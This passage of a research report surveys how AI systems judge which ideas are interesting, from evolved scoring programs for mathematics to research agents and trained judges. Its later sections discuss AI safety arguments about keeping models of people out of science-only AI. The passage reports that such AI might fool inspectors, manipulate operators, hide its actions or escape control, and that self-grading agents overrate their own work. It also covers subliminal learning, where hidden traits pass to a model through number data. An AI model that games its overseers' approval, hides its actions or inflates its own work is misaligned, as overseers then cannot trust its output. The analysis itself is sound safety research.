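| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

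The evolved programs clearly beat the hand-written ones in arithmetic and the finite field. Their lead in counting is small and may be partly luck, because the best of many programs tested in 16 trials each will usually have had a few lucky trials.

Abstraction, the new part of EvoAbstract, made no clear difference. Starting from arithmetic, EvoAbstract's average was slightly higher than FunSearch's, but its four runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 10.5). FunSearch did better from the other two starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the named functions speed up the early rounds but then cause "lock-in", where GPT-4o-mini keeps combining the same pieces.

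The comparison is also a little unfair to HR. Its users weighted the measures to suit what they were looking for, but here the measures were used one at a time or with equal weights. Nobody tuned the weights against the textbook list, so the results don't show how much of the gain required new programs. One of the measures, novelty, may also have been reversed. As printed, its formula gives a concept a higher score when many other concepts have the same examples, which is the opposite of HR's definition. If the experiments used that formula, it could explain why novelty did about as well as random choice.

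The best hand-written measure, comprehensibility, favours concepts that take few steps to build. GPT-4o's programs often favoured concepts that take many. One of them gave its largest weight to a term that grows with the number of steps, and the search it guided produced more and more convoluted objects. Most of the deep concepts that FERMAT can build are junk. A deep chain of earlier results was one of the best signs of an important theorem in Mathlib, but somebody had already thought every theorem there worth writing down.

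The theories remained elementary. Starting from counting, the search reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. In the finite field, it defined x + x + x but never conjectured that this is always zero. It found few of the listed conjectures in any setting, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to build a definition. Primes were a bottleneck because many later items on the list depend on them. By the time the search reached primes, the theory had grown so large that the search seldom picked a useful next step.

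### Reading a winning program

The best program that EvoAbstract found starting from counting is a weighted sum of ten parts. The part with the largest weight, 0.2, is "influence", roughly the share of the theory that a concept comes from or has led to. The number of steps behind a concept and the number of its direct links each have a weight of 0.15. The parts with smaller weights include the concept's age, whether it has a proof, and how many different rules were used to build it. The program then multiplies the total by 1.3 for definitions and 1.2 for conjectures.

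The code is short enough that a reader can check whether each part does what its name suggests, and the part called "uniqueness" does not. It counts the examples that are not also non-examples and divides by the number of examples plus one. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example of the same concept, so the score depends only on how many examples FERMAT has stored. A concept with nine examples always scores 9/10, no matter how many other concepts have the same nine.

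"Example balance" has a different fault. It divides the number of examples by the number of non-examples plus one. A concept with 20 of each scores 20/21, which adds about 0.05 to the total after weighting. A concept with 40 examples and no non-examples scores 40, which adds 2, about ten times the most that influence can normally add. Unless the function that adds up the parts applies a cap, the program strongly favours concepts that are true of everything, which are usually trivial.

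Reading the code is not enough to predict where a search will go, because the effects build up over many steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues learned from the finished theories that their best programs scored equality too highly. Equality is essential at the start, but the search kept returning to it and produced many redundant or empty statements.

### A finished program and a live judge

When GPT-4o judges whether a robot task is interesting, it can draw on anything it has learned, including what people find fun to watch, and nobody can list everything that influenced its judgment. EvoAbstract's program can use only the values its 17 functions return, none of which describe people. Its scores might still reflect human taste, but it cannot predict what a person believes or wants. It also gives the same score every time, and it is fast enough to score every definition at every step of a one-minute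 trial.

The drawback is that the program doesn't take into account what a concept means. If two concepts have the same position in the network and the same numbers of examples and non-examples, they get the same score, even if one is beautiful and the other is arbitrary. A language model that judged each concept directly might be able to tell them apart.

People did shape the program, mostly through the reward. The textbook behind the number-theory list comes from the training of the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a program earns points for leading to what its writers considered worth teaching. The individual trials involve no human ratings, but people selected the contents of the list used to decide which programs survive. *What makes a theorem interesting?* describes the measure as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what humans select,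 which is true only of the trials. EvoAbstract's programs and Gangloff's weights, which were fitted to mathematicians' choices of theorems, therefore both depend on recorded human judgments.

People also chose the starting concepts and the rules for combining them. Lenat came to believe AM had worked largely because its programming language, LISP, is so close to mathematics that small changes to the code often produced a meaningful concept. FERMAT's rules give it a similar advantage, since repeating, counting and "there exists" are operations mathematicians use all the time.

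Human knowledge can also enter through the language model. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of mathematics, and in its unaided attempts it was explicitly prompted for "characteristics that mathematicians would find interesting". Yet the average program from those attempts hardly beat random choice, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote much better ones once it had scores to learn from. So without feedback, little of whatever GPT-4o knows about mathematicians' interests reached the code. GPT-4o-mini's main contribution may have been changing rules while keeping them working and sensible, which Lenat had struggled to engineer. No experiment replaced the language model with random edits, so it is hard to say how much its knowledge of mathematics added.

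### Can a measure trained on the known find the unknown?

The reward is a weak guide to new mathematics because a brilliant concept that isn't in the textbook scores nothing, the same as a useless one. Each trial is limited to a minute, so time spent on unlisted ideas leaves less for listed ones, and evolution will tend to favour programs that stay close to the textbook. We can't tell from the experiments how serious this is, because the same list guided evolution and provided the final scores. A stricter test would hide part of the list, perhaps everything discovered after 1800, and check whether programs evolved on the rest lead to the hidden concepts.

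Tsoukalas and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They call their work a starting point and hope that extensions, such as connecting FERMAT to Lean, could lead to new mathematics. A better reply is that the program contains no copy of the list and no reference to primes or divisors. If undiscovered concepts worth attention have the same kinds of links and examples as the known ones, practice on the known ones should help to find them.

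That condition is doubtful, especially for definitions, whose form was a poor guide to their value in Mathlib. Later use was a better guide. EvoAbstract's program has an advantage here over a score computed once, because "influence" counts what a concept has led to, so an old definition's score can rise as the theory grows around it. But a definition that FERMAT is only considering has led to nothing yet, so the program can score it only by its form and origins.

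Older systems show that a search can find new results without aiming for known ones. HR found 14 number sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, 13 of them apparently new to mathematics. A sequence can be missing from the encyclopedia without being important, but Colton and colleagues also report theorems about these sequences. One is that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. For example, 4 has three divisors (1, 2 and 4), and they sum to 7.

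Graffiti, a program from the 1980s that makes conjectures mainly about graphs (networks of points and lines), comes closer to showing value. Mathematicians have written more than 60 papers about its conjectures. Graffiti conjectures that one sum of quantities is never larger than another. Its creator, Siemion Fajtlowicz, supplied quantities that graph theorists already cared about and that often took a lot of computation, so a proved limit on any of them would be useful. He also threw out conjectures that were easy to prove. A reward for EvoAbstract could similarly give points for new limits on such quantities instead of for items in a textbook. People would still have to say which quantities matter, but they wouldn't need to know the results in advance.

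## Research agents that rate their own ideas

EvoAbstract could check its searches against a textbook, but an agent that does new research has no answer list and must decide which ideas to test without knowing how they will turn out. One early solution was to have the agent grade its own ideas. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built with the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that automates machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A language model scores each idea out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

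### What the marks do

The design borrows its growing archive from open-ended search (Jeff Clune, who worked on MAP-Elites and OMNI, is a co-author). It works like this:

1. The user supplies working code for a small experiment, such as training a model to draw simple shapes, and one or two sample ideas.
2. The language model reads the archive of earlier ideas and proposes an interesting new one, with a plan and the three marks.
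3. The model searches a database of papers and labels the idea novel or not. The system drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
4. A coding assistant runs the experiments, and the system writes a paper about the results.
5. An automated reviewer, based on GPT-4o, scores the paper as a conference reviewer would. The idea and its review go into the archive.

The system does not rank ideas by their marks, so it does not try the most interesting ones first. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the code and found that only the novelty label affected what happened next. The marks may still influence later ideas, because the model reads the archive before it proposes more, but neither study measured this. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the reviews did not influence later ideas, because the system generated new ideas without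 waiting for the reviews. The model's sense of what is interesting therefore mattered mainly when it was asked to propose an interesting idea, much as in OMNI-EPIC.

The marks would probably have been a poor guide anyway. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed splitting a small drawing model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. It gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. The system's own reviewer then gave the paper 5 and rejected it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can overrate its ideas. In the same set of experiments, it labelled 49 of its 51 ideas novel, but the 38 finished papers averaged only 3.8, and a paper accepted at the conference in question typically gets about 6. (An interesting idea can still lead to a weak paper, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.)

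The automated reviewer is also a weak judge. On 500 papers from a 2022 conference, its scores correlated at 0.18 with the average of the human reviewers' scores, while two human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.14. The higher figure doesn't show that it is better than a person, because an average is less noisy than a single score. If each paper had three reviewers, a fourth person's scores would be expected to correlate with their average at about 0.21.

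### Where people still did the choosing

Beel and colleagues asked the system for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. It labelled all ten of its ideas novel, along with the two sample ideas the researchers had supplied. One of the ten was micro-batching, a well-known training technique. One of the samples was e-fold cross-validation, and the database the system searched contained papers with that exact term. Beel and colleagues blame these mistakes on the system's reliance on matching keywords.

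Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and its reviewer rejected them all. These rejections are weak evidence that the system can criticize its own work, because the reviewer also rejected nine of ten papers by people, and human reviewers had rejected the one it accepted.

The next version did better, but people made the choices that depended most on judging what was interesting. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) had the system generate about forty ideas for a workshop on negative and unexpected results. They picked three, partly for their "potential interest", ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each idea. One of the three papers scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had arranged beforehand. It reported that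 a method for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways did not work.

Within each run, a language model chose which experiments to continue, but it used criteria such as measured performance and plot quality. Yamada and colleagues compare their own role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that the system would not have needed this help if they had been willing to submit everything. That is true of getting a paper accepted, but submitting everything would not show that the system can tell which of its ideas are good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accordingly recommends that evaluations of such systems report human intervention and scientific significance separately.

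### Asking the scientists an idea is meant for

A more direct test is to ask researchers whether they find the ideas interesting. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) recruited 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. All but six worked at natural-science institutes. GPT-4 wrote 48 project suggestions per leader, each for a possible collaboration with an unnamed colleague. The leaders rated how interesting the suggestions were on a scale from 1 to 5.

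The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40, and the most common rating was 1. But about a quarter of the suggestions got a 4 or 5, so there was something for a judge to find. Gu and Krenn tested two judges on about 3,000 of the suggestions:

- GPT-4o read pairs of suggestions, along with the titles of the researcher's recent papers, and chose the one that the researcher would find more interesting. A chess-style rating system turned tens of thousands of these choices into a ranking.
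- A small neural network never read the suggestions. It used 25 measurements of where the main concepts sit in a network built from 58 million papers, such as how many other concepts each one appears with. It learned from the leaders' ratings of other suggestions.

GPT-4o ranked a highly rated suggestion above a lower-rated one 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the network and 50% for guessing. Using either would save a scientist some reading, though a little under half of the suggestions in each one's top five were highly rated. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its lead over GPT-3.5 (60%) suggests that newer models might do better.

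Generating better ideas may be harder than ranking them. In a small extra test, six physicists rated ideas from GPT-4, the newer GPT-5.2, and doctoral students who had ten minutes for each idea. GPT-4's ideas averaged 2.50, GPT-5.2's 2.58 and the students' 2.47, which are too close to tell apart.

Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early signal that an idea deserves more thought, and they note that an idea can be important but obvious, or interesting but impractical. Even a perfect predictor of these ratings would therefore predict only curiosity, which is one part of importance. The leaders gave lower ratings when the proposed colleague worked further from their own field. They may dislike interdisciplinary projects or simply prefer ideas close to their own work, and the study can't separate these explanations.

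### Hypotheses that match later papers

Another way to test ideas is to wait and see what scientists publish, which avoids relying on opinions. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several agents propose, revise and criticise hypotheses, mostly about medical and biological data. A critic model compares hypotheses without being shown their source. The system then trains the agents' language model on the actions that produced the preferred hypotheses, so a model's judgments directly shape later ideas, unlike in The AI Scientist.

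To test the results, Zhong and colleagues collected 16,440 publications and counted the hypotheses that matched something published after the cutoff date they set for each model. The collection ended in mid-October 2026.

| Model | Hypotheses with a match | Rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryRSI | 74 of 1,176 | 6.3% | April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 14 of 257 | 5.4% | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 of 36 | 2.8% | August 2026 |
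| GPT-6 | 59 of 2,341 | 2.5% | varies by version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 131 | 2.3% | May 2026 |

The standard for a match is loose. A later paper counts if it offers something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis, such as a measurement, a comparison or a gap in the evidence, even if it neither confirms nor proposes the hypothesis. The models also had very different periods in which to find a match, about eighteen months for DiscoveryRSI and five for Claude Opus 5. That difference can't explain the whole ranking, since DeepSeek came second with the shortest period.

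The gap between DiscoveryRSI and Claude seems to come mostly from formatting. Before GPT-6 Luna judged whether a hypothesis matched a paper, a program checked whether the first 6,000 characters of the hypothesis shared at least three significant words with the paper. Claude's proposals were typically about 41,000 characters long, and notes on sources and revisions could fill the opening. Only 11.5% of Claude's proposals passed the check, compared with 30.2% of DiscoveryRSI's. Among those that passed, the match rates were almost identical (20.0% and 20.8%). When Zhong and colleagues used only the titles for the word check, 95 of Claude's 131 proposals passed instead of 15, but they did not judge the new candidates.

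#### What a match is evidence of

If an agent's finding closely matched later work, it would show that the agent can find a question that specialists also considered worth their time, without copying their answer. *Kosmos* (2025) offers a stronger example of this than DiscoveryRSI. It describes an agent that analyses a dataset toward a goal set by the user. Three of the agent's findings reproduced results from unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that it had not read during the run. However, people had chosen the data and the goal, which determined much of what was worth finding.

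A match doesn't show that the question is important, because scientists publish a great deal of routine work. A hypothesis in a crowded field is also more likely to match something than one in a quiet field. DiscoveryRSI's rate was 16.9% for drug targets and 2.3% for clinical and population health, which is unlikely to mean that drug targets are seven times as important. Zhong and colleagues could have measured this effect by counting matches for dull hypotheses drawn from the same datasets.

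A missing match is even harder to interpret. The best hypothesis in the set might score zero because nobody else has thought of it, just as a brilliant concept would if it were missing from EvoAbstract's textbook. A few months is also very little time for a medical study.

The system's other results give more direct but mixed evidence about importance. After two rounds of training, a separate model's average rating of the hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10. Falsifiability rose from 4.00 to 6.20, but importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and novelty from 4.87 to 4.58. One plausible reason is that a critic can check the text of a plan for controls but has to guess whether anyone needs the answer. Human reviewers rated DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses slightly more important than GPT-6 Luna's (3.10 against 2.94 out of 4) and equally novel (2.31 each).

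### Choosing the main finding

Research also requires difficult judgments of interest after an experiment, to decide which of many results matters. For example, the method in The AI Scientist's paper on the two-branch model improved the drawings, but Lu and colleagues doubted the paper's explanation. They thought the network might be working as a "mixture of experts", in which different parts specialise in different inputs, and that this was more promising to study. The paper missed that possibility, and it also described a result that was 3.3% worse as an improvement.

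Current models are far more capable but still have trouble here. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, including planning research projects. The group grades models by the standard it expects of its staff, and the top models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the staff standard. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

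They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for any agent that grades itself, because it may give an idea a high mark only for being the kind of idea it would produce. Hong's result concerns finished work and may not fully apply to rough ideas, but The AI Scientist's generous marks are consistent with it. Using a different model as the judge would help only if the two models had different tastes, and GPT-4o and o3 had mostly similar tastes when they rated AutoCode's programming problems.

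These tests use the standard of one organisation, Epoch. A finding that is central for Epoch's readers might be minor for others, and a model could have fallen short partly because it lacked information about what those readers wanted.

### Training a judge on what scientists reward

Developers can train a judge on a record of what scientists liked, instead of hoping that a model has absorbed good taste. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, using ratings from 6,749 scientists. Each scientist rated hypotheses that language models had written from the background and research question of the scientist's own recent paper, scoring them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the scientist's willingness to adopt them. Judges without this training did poorly, with correlations to the scientists' ratings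 no higher than 0.35 on any of these measures.

The trained judge, a fairly small model, gives every hypothesis a score s. It learns from pairs that the same scientist rated differently, using this rule for the chance that the scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, and requires a bigger lead where the scientist's ratings were further apart. On new pairs in biology, the judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel in 69% of cases, compared with 49% for the best ready-made preference model. As a rough comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which of a pair is better about 61% of the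 time, though judging finished papers is a different task.

Training a judge on human ratings makes clear whose interest it is predicting, which a prompt asking for "interesting" ideas does not. Researchers can then study the raters. Bao and colleagues did so and found that scientists preferred ideas resembling their own, which they rated as less novel but more likely to be true. An idea's perceived probability of being true affected their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its perceived novelty. Biologists and medical researchers were more cautious than social scientists. A judge trained to predict adoption would reproduce this caution and could steer a search toward work that its raters were already doing.

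Citations are easier to collect than expert ratings, but they measure different things. A third of Gu and Krenn's suggestions started from pairs of concepts that no paper had yet combined, chosen by a network trained to predict whether a combination would gain at least ten citations within three years. The group leaders gave these suggestions an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for suggestions that started from random pairs. The difference is small and could be chance. Concepts that already had more citations showed a clearer pattern in the same direction, with higher predicted impact but less interest from the leaders. A popular topic attracts citations partly because so many people write about it, so a judge trained on citations would tend to favor popular topics.

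Models with no extra training also pick up fashions. Bao and colleagues tested 26 models, and every one proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than people did. They suspect that the models learned this from published science, where such results seldom appear. The AI Scientist-v2's accepted paper did report a negative result, but the workshop that accepted it had asked for negative results.

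### Importance that depends on what people need

A theorem's structure partly indicates its importance, because the depth of the earlier results it builds on helps predict which theorems people single out. Something similar may be true in basic science, where a mechanism that explains many separate observations is valuable regardless of its intended use.

Structure in data can also guide a search without a judge of interest, but people must first decide which outcome is worth explaining. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents HypAgent, which receives a large table and one outcome, such as whether a customer leaves a shop, and looks for causes. Each time it accepts an explanation, it subtracts the variation in the outcome that the explanation accounts for, so the next round concentrates on what is still unexplained. The researchers tested it on artificial data with 351 hidden causes,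 where they could change a variable and check what happened to the outcome. HypAgent found 51% of the causes, and 47% of its proposals were correct.

In medicine, most of a finding's importance comes from that earlier decision. One of DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses concerns patients leaving intensive care whose blood tests suggest that their kidneys are recovering while they still produce little urine. The hypothesis is that this mismatch, if it keeps recurring, predicts death or a return to intensive care within 48 hours. If the mismatch predicted equally well whether patients had left on a Tuesday, the statistics would look the same, but the finding would be only a curiosity. The first result matters because people want to survive, and that fact isn't in the table of measurements.

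Some of these needs are easy to write down. A search program given the number of patients with each disease, the years of life they lose to it and the price of existing treatments could rank questions without predicting anyone's reactions. Other needs are harder to list in advance, such as whether patients would accept a daily injection for a slightly lower risk, or which side effects they would find unbearable. Doctors, medical students and doctoral students in the biosciences rated the importance of DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses, and patients might have ranked them differently.

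## Science-only AI that borrows a judge trained on human text

Science-only AI would, by design, know nothing about people, so it could not work out which medical findings patients would want. Whether it could safely borrow a judge trained on human text depends on why researchers want to withhold knowledge of people and how much of that knowledge the judge's verdicts would reveal.

### Reasons to keep human models out

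The main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system doesn't model what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers first try it on made-up cities, and the designs look reasonable. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good is probably good. But if it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may produce designs that please the developers more than they help passengers.

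As an invented example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the inspectors approve all of those. If the system has no human model, they also approve one bad design in ten. Out of 100 designs, they approve 50 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 91% of the approved designs are good. If the system understands the inspectors, it gets nine bad designs in ten past them. They then approve 50 good designs and 45 bad ones, and the figure drops to 53%. Their approval is now hardly evidence that a design is good, even though they are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

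Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. When inspectors reject a design, the developers change the system and try again, and after enough rounds a version may happen to fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it runs. A judge of interestingness, however, could apply such pressure thousands of times in a single search.

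They also worry about bugs. A faulty program may misuse its knowledge, and the worst outcomes require knowledge of what people care about. If a mistake reversed a system's goal, for example, it would be better for the goal to concern puzzles than human preferences. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI caused a small-scale reversal of this kind by flipping the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

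Knowledge of people would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators or hide what it was doing. Even if a system correctly cared about human values, outsiders could threaten those values to get what they wanted from it. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people who pursue goals might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this last possibility adds only a little risk.

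Defenders of the restriction have since emphasized oversight more. Developers may eventually have tools that show roughly what a system is thinking about. These should make it much easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A ban on all thoughts about people would then be easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative ones.

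### Removing knowledge or removing goals

STEM AI is a 2020 proposal to train a science-only system on abstract problems and use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. The benefits could be very large, since curing a disease may only require solving such problems. However, a system that thinks only about science could build another model that thinks about other things. It also couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it.

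In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach, a system called Scientist AI that would keep its knowledge of people but have no goals. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, but it would only estimate probabilities in answer to questions, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers.

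In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of Scientist AI that LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, is developing. They want it to explain everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". It needs to cover behaviour because one of its main jobs would be to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would harm someone. Despite its name, then, Scientist AI is not science-only AI. Someone could use it to write propaganda or model voters, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and STEM AI would mostly avoid this risk. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, and they hope a public version could be safe if, among other limits, users couldn't ask it how people or other agents would behave.

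The two accounts also differ on who decides what to investigate. In the 2025 plan, part of the system proposes the experiments that should reveal the most about competing theories, and people carry them out. The 2026 version does not seek new information. If two theories fit all the data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not try to find out which is right. Fornasiere and colleagues add that human interests rightly shape human science. Their design therefore needs someone outside the system to decide which questions are worth answering.

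### Can a useful system know nothing about people?

Critics of *Thoughts on Human Models* reply that a system can't be very useful without information about what people want. A powerful system could do an enormous number of things, but people want only a few of them, and each bit of information about their wishes halves the possibilities. A system with enough of this information to be useful would understand people well, they argue, even if nobody set out to teach it about them. Developers who kept the information out would have a weaker product than their competitors. The critics conclude that it would be better to accept human models and learn to manage them.

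This objection is strong against a general assistant built without human models, but weaker against scientific tools. People can supply many of the bits by choosing the task, and the system doesn't have to know why they chose it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't predict what a biologist wants, but it is useful because its designers picked a problem that biologists cared about. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that people are still left with the hard job of turning a vague wish into an exact task, and that exact instructions often leave out something people care about. An open-ended search makes this job harder because it keeps needing new tasks.

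Another objection is that scientific text also describes people. A physics paper records what its authors found surprising, which doubts they expected from reviewers and who paid for the work. Papers in medicine and psychology contain much more information about people. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people write for purposes such as persuasion, so a model trained on their text learns how people pursue those purposes as well as facts about the world. They propose labeling each claim with its source. This helps a model separate what is true from what someone has said, but also teaches it more about the people making the claims.

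Developers could avoid most of this by training on measurements and equations instead of papers. Even a table of measurements reflects what somebody thought worth measuring, but the training data doesn't need to be entirely free of human concepts, a standard that one critic suggested perhaps only quantum field theory meets. The aim is to prevent particular harms, such as manipulation, and knowing that astronomers look at bright stars more often than faint ones would do little to help an AI manipulate them.

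### A physics system that has to choose experiments

The following example is original to this report. Suppose developers train a system from scratch on simulations and on measurements from an automated laboratory, without any written text. The system describes each possible experiment as a list of settings for lasers, magnets and furnaces. It has 10,000 candidate experiments, but the laboratory has time to run only 1,000.

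The 2025 plan for Scientist AI offers a way to choose without human taste, which is to pick the experiments with the highest information gain. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information gain is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterwards. If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is H(0.5), or 1 bit. An experiment that points to the right theory 90% of the time leaves H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so it gains 0.53 bits.

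But testing whether a new alloy conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature could have exactly the same information gain as testing which of two scratches on the furnace door is deeper. Someone has to decide which uncertainties count, just as someone has to choose the axes in MAP-Elites. The developers could count only theories that apply widely, since a general law changes many predictions and the depth of a scratch changes almost none. That might be enough for fundamental physics, but it wouldn't help the system choose between two equally informative alloys when only one is cheap enough for power lines.

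To fill this gap, the developers could have a language model judge each candidate as the system proposes it, accepting one in ten. Its verdicts would bring in human taste, and also human purposes if its prompt mentioned power lines or it inferred that people would want them. The model of people would be inside the judge. As long as the verdicts only decided which experiments the laboratory ran, the physics system would learn about the judge only indirectly, from which of its proposals came back with results. If the developers also trained the system to propose things the judge accepts, it would start to learn what the judge tends to accept. It would learn much more about people if the judge also commented on its reasoning, because people's standards for good reasoning reflect many human habits.

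An option that takes less compute is to have the judge label 10,000 old proposals once, train a small network to copy its verdicts, and then disconnect the judge. The network would learn the judge's taste, and any purposes behind the labels, during training, and these would then stay fixed. A small network that reads only laboratory settings has little use for a model of humans, although nobody could confirm this by reading its weights. Its mistakes would also stay fixed, so a long search could find and exploit them.

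A third possibility is a readable formula, with weights fitted to records of which experiments physicists chose to follow up, much as Gangloff fitted weights to the theorems that mathematicians single out. The weights would reflect the physicists' taste, as well as their purposes, which would depend on the records chosen, since physicists who work on batteries follow up different results from those who study black holes. Anyone could check that no term in the formula described people. The formula would miss anything its features didn't measure, including some of the physicists' reasons for their choices.

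Finally, the developers could do without a judge. The system would fill a broad archive of possible experiments, sorted by physical axes such as temperature and pressure, and physicists would pick the ones to run. The system wouldn't learn the physicists' taste, purposes or models of people unless the developers trained it on their choices. But the physicists would have time to look closely at perhaps a few hundred candidates, so the archive would have to be small or well organised, and somebody would have to choose its axes by hand.

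### How much information a judge can pass on

The formula for uncertainty also limits what a judge's verdicts can convey. If a filter accepts one proposal in ten, each verdict carries at most H(0.1) bits:

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.47

For 10,000 verdicts, that comes to about 4,700 bits, or fewer than 600 characters of plain text. This limit covers everything the verdicts reveal about the judge, including its opinions on physics, so the share that concerns people would be smaller. The limit doesn't depend on how much the judge knows.

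Marks from 0 to 9 could carry up to 3.32 bits each, or about 33,000 bits over 10,000 proposals. Tasks written in prose can carry far more, and they can describe people directly. English text holds very roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-word task might contain 1,800 bits, and 10,000 such tasks would contain 18 million, nearly 4,000 times as much as the filter could pass.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Most information that could reach the physics system |
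|---|---|---|
| Live judge | 10,000 verdicts, one in ten accepted | 4,700 bits, rising as the search continues |
| Small scorer | Trained once on the same 10,000 verdicts | 4,700 bits in total |
| Readable formula | 15 weights of 10 bits each | 150 bits |
| People choosing | 20 picks from an archive of 10,000 | 205 bits per round, or none if the picks never reach the system |
| Model that writes tasks | 10,000 tasks of 300 words | 18 million bits |

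If the small scorer was trained from random weights, it can't reveal more about the judge than it learned from the original verdicts, even if it rates a billion proposals. A scorer made by shrinking the judge itself could retain much more. The figure for the formula also excludes any information that the choice of features reveals about the judge.

Even a few bits from a judge can have a large effect. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a million, and a system that designs its own proposals can control which questions the judge answers. A few bits can also bring out something a system has already partly learned. If a physics system had picked up some knowledge of people from carelessly chosen training data, a judge's verdicts could reward it for using that knowledge. The calculation can therefore show that a filter couldn't have taught a system human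 psychology from nothing, but it can't show that the resulting system is safe.

### Traits that travel through numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning give a more surprising reason for caution. In the original 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the second model sometimes expressed a love of cats too, and even responded to questions with "Purrfect!" Checking the training data for references to animals would not have revealed the problem, because the data contained none.

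The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model, the trained model that developers start from when they make a new version. One explanation is that copies of a base model store their tendencies in the same places, so training one copy to imitate the other's numbers also shifts its other tendencies in the same direction. A model built from a different base stores its tendencies differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't have that effect.

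A judge can pass on a preference without writing anything. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a copy of it with a hidden favourite animal picked the best and worst. Training on these choices shifted the first model toward the judge's favourite, though less clearly for pandas than for cats and lions. Picking a best and a worst from five can convey up to 4.3 bits, which is more than the one bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues count, but still very little.

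*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a live judge. A small model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, eight at a time. A judge with a favourite animal scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of list more likely. Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 48 set-ups, 17 showed a clear shift toward the judge's favourite. The shifts were small. A mid-sized one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and only two set-ups showed signs of a change in which animal the model named.

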